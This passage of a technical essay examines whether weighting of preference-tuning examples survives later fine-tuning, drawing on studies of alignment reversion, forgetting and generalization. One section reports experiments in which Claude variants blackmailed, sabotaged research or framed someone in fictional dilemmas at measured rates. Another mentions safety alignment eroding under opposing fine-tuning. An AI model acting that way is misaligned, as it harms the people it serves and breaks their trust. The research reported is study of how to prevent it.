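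### Why unrelated data need not close the gap

Further training on the same pairs closes the gap because those pairs are still in the loss. Training on different data may not close it. In a linear model, training on a new example moves the parameters along that example's vector. If that vector is orthogonal to the vectors of both old examples, neither old margin changes, and the gap stays at 1.50 however long the new training lasts.

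If the vectors overlap, the gap can widen or narrow. Suppose the new example's vector has a component of 0.3 along the first old vector and 0.1 along the second, and training moves the parameters a distance of 5 along the new vector. The old margins then rise by 1.5 and 0.5, so the gap widens from 1.50 to 2.50. Swapping the two components would narrow it to 0.50, and equal components would leave it unchanged. The new training stops once it has fitted the new example, regardless of its effect on the old margins.

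A language model uses the same parameters for nearly everything it does, so exact orthogonality is unlikely, and the overlaps are hard to predict. The best available evidence comes from experiments on how well fine-tuned behaviour in general survives further training.

### Reversion toward pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. In their main experiment, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples to write positive film reviews or give safe answers. They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind.

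The models that had seen more positive examples started out better, but their scores fell faster when the opposite training began, and they ended up worse than models that had seen fewer. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a quick return to pretrained behaviour followed by resistance to moving further. The initial fall was steeper in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters were compared) and in versions of TinyLlama that had trained on more text.

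Ordinary gradient descent would produce the faster decline anyway, but not the overtaking, which is the more interesting finding. Suppose someone reverses the labels on the two toy pairs and trains with the logistic loss. A reversed pair has a gradient factor of $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.90 at a margin of $\log 9$ and 0.67 at a margin of $\log 2$. The pair that once had the larger weight therefore loses its margin about a third faster at first, because the model is now more wrong about it. But its margin can never fall below the other pair's, because if the two margins ever met, they would follow the same equation from the same value and stay together.

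If overtaking also happened with weighted preference pairs, emphasising a behaviour during preference tuning could make it less durable. That would be surprising, and these experiments are far from showing it. Ji and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on single responses, and varied the number of distinct examples rather than their weights. Their later training also directly opposed the original behaviour, which is much harsher than fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

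#### Is going back easier than going forward?

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues divided a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts, saved a checkpoint after each, and collected each checkpoint's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The difference ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.10.

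The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different texts. If earlier checkpoints generate more predictable responses, the loss on those responses will be lower for a reason unrelated to elasticity.

#### What the theory implies for weights

Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, giving shorter codes to more common patterns. When a model of fixed capacity compresses a huge pretraining corpus and a small alignment dataset together, adding a little new data degrades its compression of the alignment dataset far more than its compression of the corpus. Under their assumptions, the change in each dataset's compression is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches more under the same force.

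A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of a pair, so in the spring analogy it makes that pair's spring three times as stiff. If pretraining used 100,000 times as much data as alignment, tripling every alignment weight would reduce that ratio to about 33,000, which hardly changes the balance between the two. The weights could matter more within the alignment data, where a pair with weight 3 should shift a third as much as a pair with weight 1.

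That prediction seems to contradict the experiment. The spring analogy implies that a larger alignment dataset is more stable, yet the models trained on more positive examples declined faster. This may be because the theorem describes a model fitted to all the datasets at once, while in practice the model is trained in stages and no longer sees the alignment data when it trains on the new data. Whatever the reason, the theory can't reliably predict whether the effects of heavily weighted pairs would survive further training better or worse.

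*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the reversion is faster because more alignment training takes a model further from its stable pretrained state, which strengthens the pull back toward that state. The paper then applies this idea to single examples in the later fine-tuning data and finds that those with large gradients cause the most reversion. Their targets differ sharply from what the aligned model would have written. On this account, whether earlier alignment survives depends heavily on which examples are used in the later run.

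### Weights in the later run

Weights can also protect earlier learning if developers apply them during the later training. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, give each fine-tuning example a weight of

$$w_i = e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss under the original model and $\tau$ is the median of those losses. An example that the model already predicts perfectly has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with twice the median loss has 0.14. They compute the weights once, before training starts. This is nearly the reverse of KLDPO, whose weights grow with the current loss, and Sanyal and colleagues expect robust methods of that kind to make forgetting worse.

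They fine-tuned two language models on 395,000 mathematics examples and measured how the models' other abilities changed. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and MBPP is a set of short programming problems. The L2 penalty penalizes moving the parameters away from their original values.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 49.6 | 28.4 | 24.5 |
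| Gemma 2 2B | Unweighted | 45.6 | 16.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | L2 penalty | 48.4 | 24.8 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Weighted | 49.3 | 26.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 54.3 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unweighted | 45.3 | 17.8 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | L2 penalty | 51.3 | 33.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weighted | 51.9 | 36.0 | 65.6 |

Llama lost more than half of its programming score in unweighted training. The weights prevented nearly all of that loss but lowered its GSM8K score by 1.4 points. The penalty, a simpler method, came within a point or two of the weights. The weights reduced performance on new tasks more in image networks. Unweighted training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, from 79.0% to 36.9%. With the weights, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 76.1%, but average accuracy on the new tasks was 86.3% instead of 91.8%.

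#### Would the protection last?

Sanyal and colleagues also analyse a linear model with a squared loss and no noise, where the weights slow down learning in the direction that separates the old task from the new one. When the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, their formula says that the share of the distance to the new solution that remains after $K$ steps is

$$\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\tau+2d^2}\right)^K$$

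where $d$ is the original distance between the two solutions. With $\tau = 0.1\,d^2$, 61% of the distance remains after 10 steps, but less than 1% after 100. Unweighted training with a comparable learning rate covers the whole distance in one step. Both runs end at the same solution, so in this model the protection comes entirely from stopping before the weighted run arrives.

Real fine-tuning data may behave differently, because this weight depends on the target answer. If two answers to the same question are equally common in the data, the one that was easier for the original model gets more weight, so the ideal model favours it. That part of the effect would last as long as training kept using the weights. The experiments don't separate the two causes or include any further training of the finished models.

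They also concern general abilities, not preferences. Still, Sanyal and colleagues' weights and the gradient-based selection in *Continual Safety Alignment* both aim to reduce the influence of new examples that conflict most with the existing model. A developer who wants preference-tuned behaviour to survive later fine-tuning may get more from weighting the later data than from weighting the preference pairs. The drawback is that the hardest examples for a model are often the most important for it to learn.

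### Prompts unlike the training data

Trained behaviour can also fail to carry over to prompts that differ from the training data, even without further training. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each version misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

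| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

Every transcript in the first dataset showed the right action in a scenario close to the test, but training on it helped little. Kutasov and colleagues got responses that discussed ethics by adding instructions to the prompt, which they removed before training. The advice data were much less like the test, because in them the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

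The advice data also improved the model's overall result in a separate automated audit more than either set of dilemmas similar to the test did. Training directly on situations like the test can therefore produce a good test score without changing the model's behavior much elsewhere.

#### Emphasis and content

None of these experiments varied per-example weights, but some give evidence about what weighting can achieve. Kutasov and colleagues tried using a preference model's scores to select transcripts for the first dataset, which amounts to giving each candidate a weight of zero or one. This worked even less well than the simple filter that produced the 15% figure. They suspect that the preference model's scores were a poor measure of behaviour in these situations. Rewriting the responses, by contrast, reduced misbehaviour to 3% with about the same amount of text.

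If one transcript in ten contained good ethical reasoning, a weight of 9 would give those transcripts half of the total weight but reduce the effective sample size to 36%. That might help a lot. If no transcript contained such reasoning, weighting could not add it. Weights therefore seem most promising for generalization when a dataset is mixed and developers can identify the examples that teach the right lesson. In this case, the preference model apparently could not be used to identify them.

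In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they should follow, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with the same alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. Any weights on the fine-tuning examples would have been identical too. How a model generalizes from its fine-tuning evidently depends on what it learned beforehand, and weights on the preference pairs do not change that earlier learning.

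The results of training also depend on the model. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the training improved behaviour in areas it had not covered and made the model more robust to prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. The gains were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

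These successes may be exceptions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that alignment training often fails to generalize well and that attempts to shape Claude's character tend to change it only in narrow settings. The post sets out research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it comes from people who study the trained models closely. If changing the content of training often has such narrow effects, there is little reason to expect that reweighting existing pairs alone would have broader ones.

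### Testing persistence directly

Kutasov and colleagues came closest to running the experiment that would show how long the effect of weights lasts. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those were then trained on higher-quality fine-tuning data. All four then went through reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task, and the versions with better early training kept their advantage throughout. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the models in the same direction as the earlier training, so this was an easy test of whether the advantage would last.

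The same design would work for weights. Developers could train one model with weighted pairs and another with equal weights, then give both the same further training. None of these studies did that. A useful version would train each model further in three separate runs, using the original pairs with equal weights, unrelated instructions and reversed preferences. If the linear picture is roughly right, the difference between the two models should shrink steadily when they train on the original pairs and could persist when they train on unrelated instructions. The experiment would need several random seeds, because Byrd and Lipton found that after long training the weights mattered no more than the starting point did.

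The test also needs a clear difference between the weighted and unweighted models before further training. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, weighted and plain DPO had nearly identical benchmark scores, so comparing those scores again after more training would not show whether the weights' effect survived. A more sensitive measure would be reward margins on held-out pairs, grouped by the weight that similar training pairs received.
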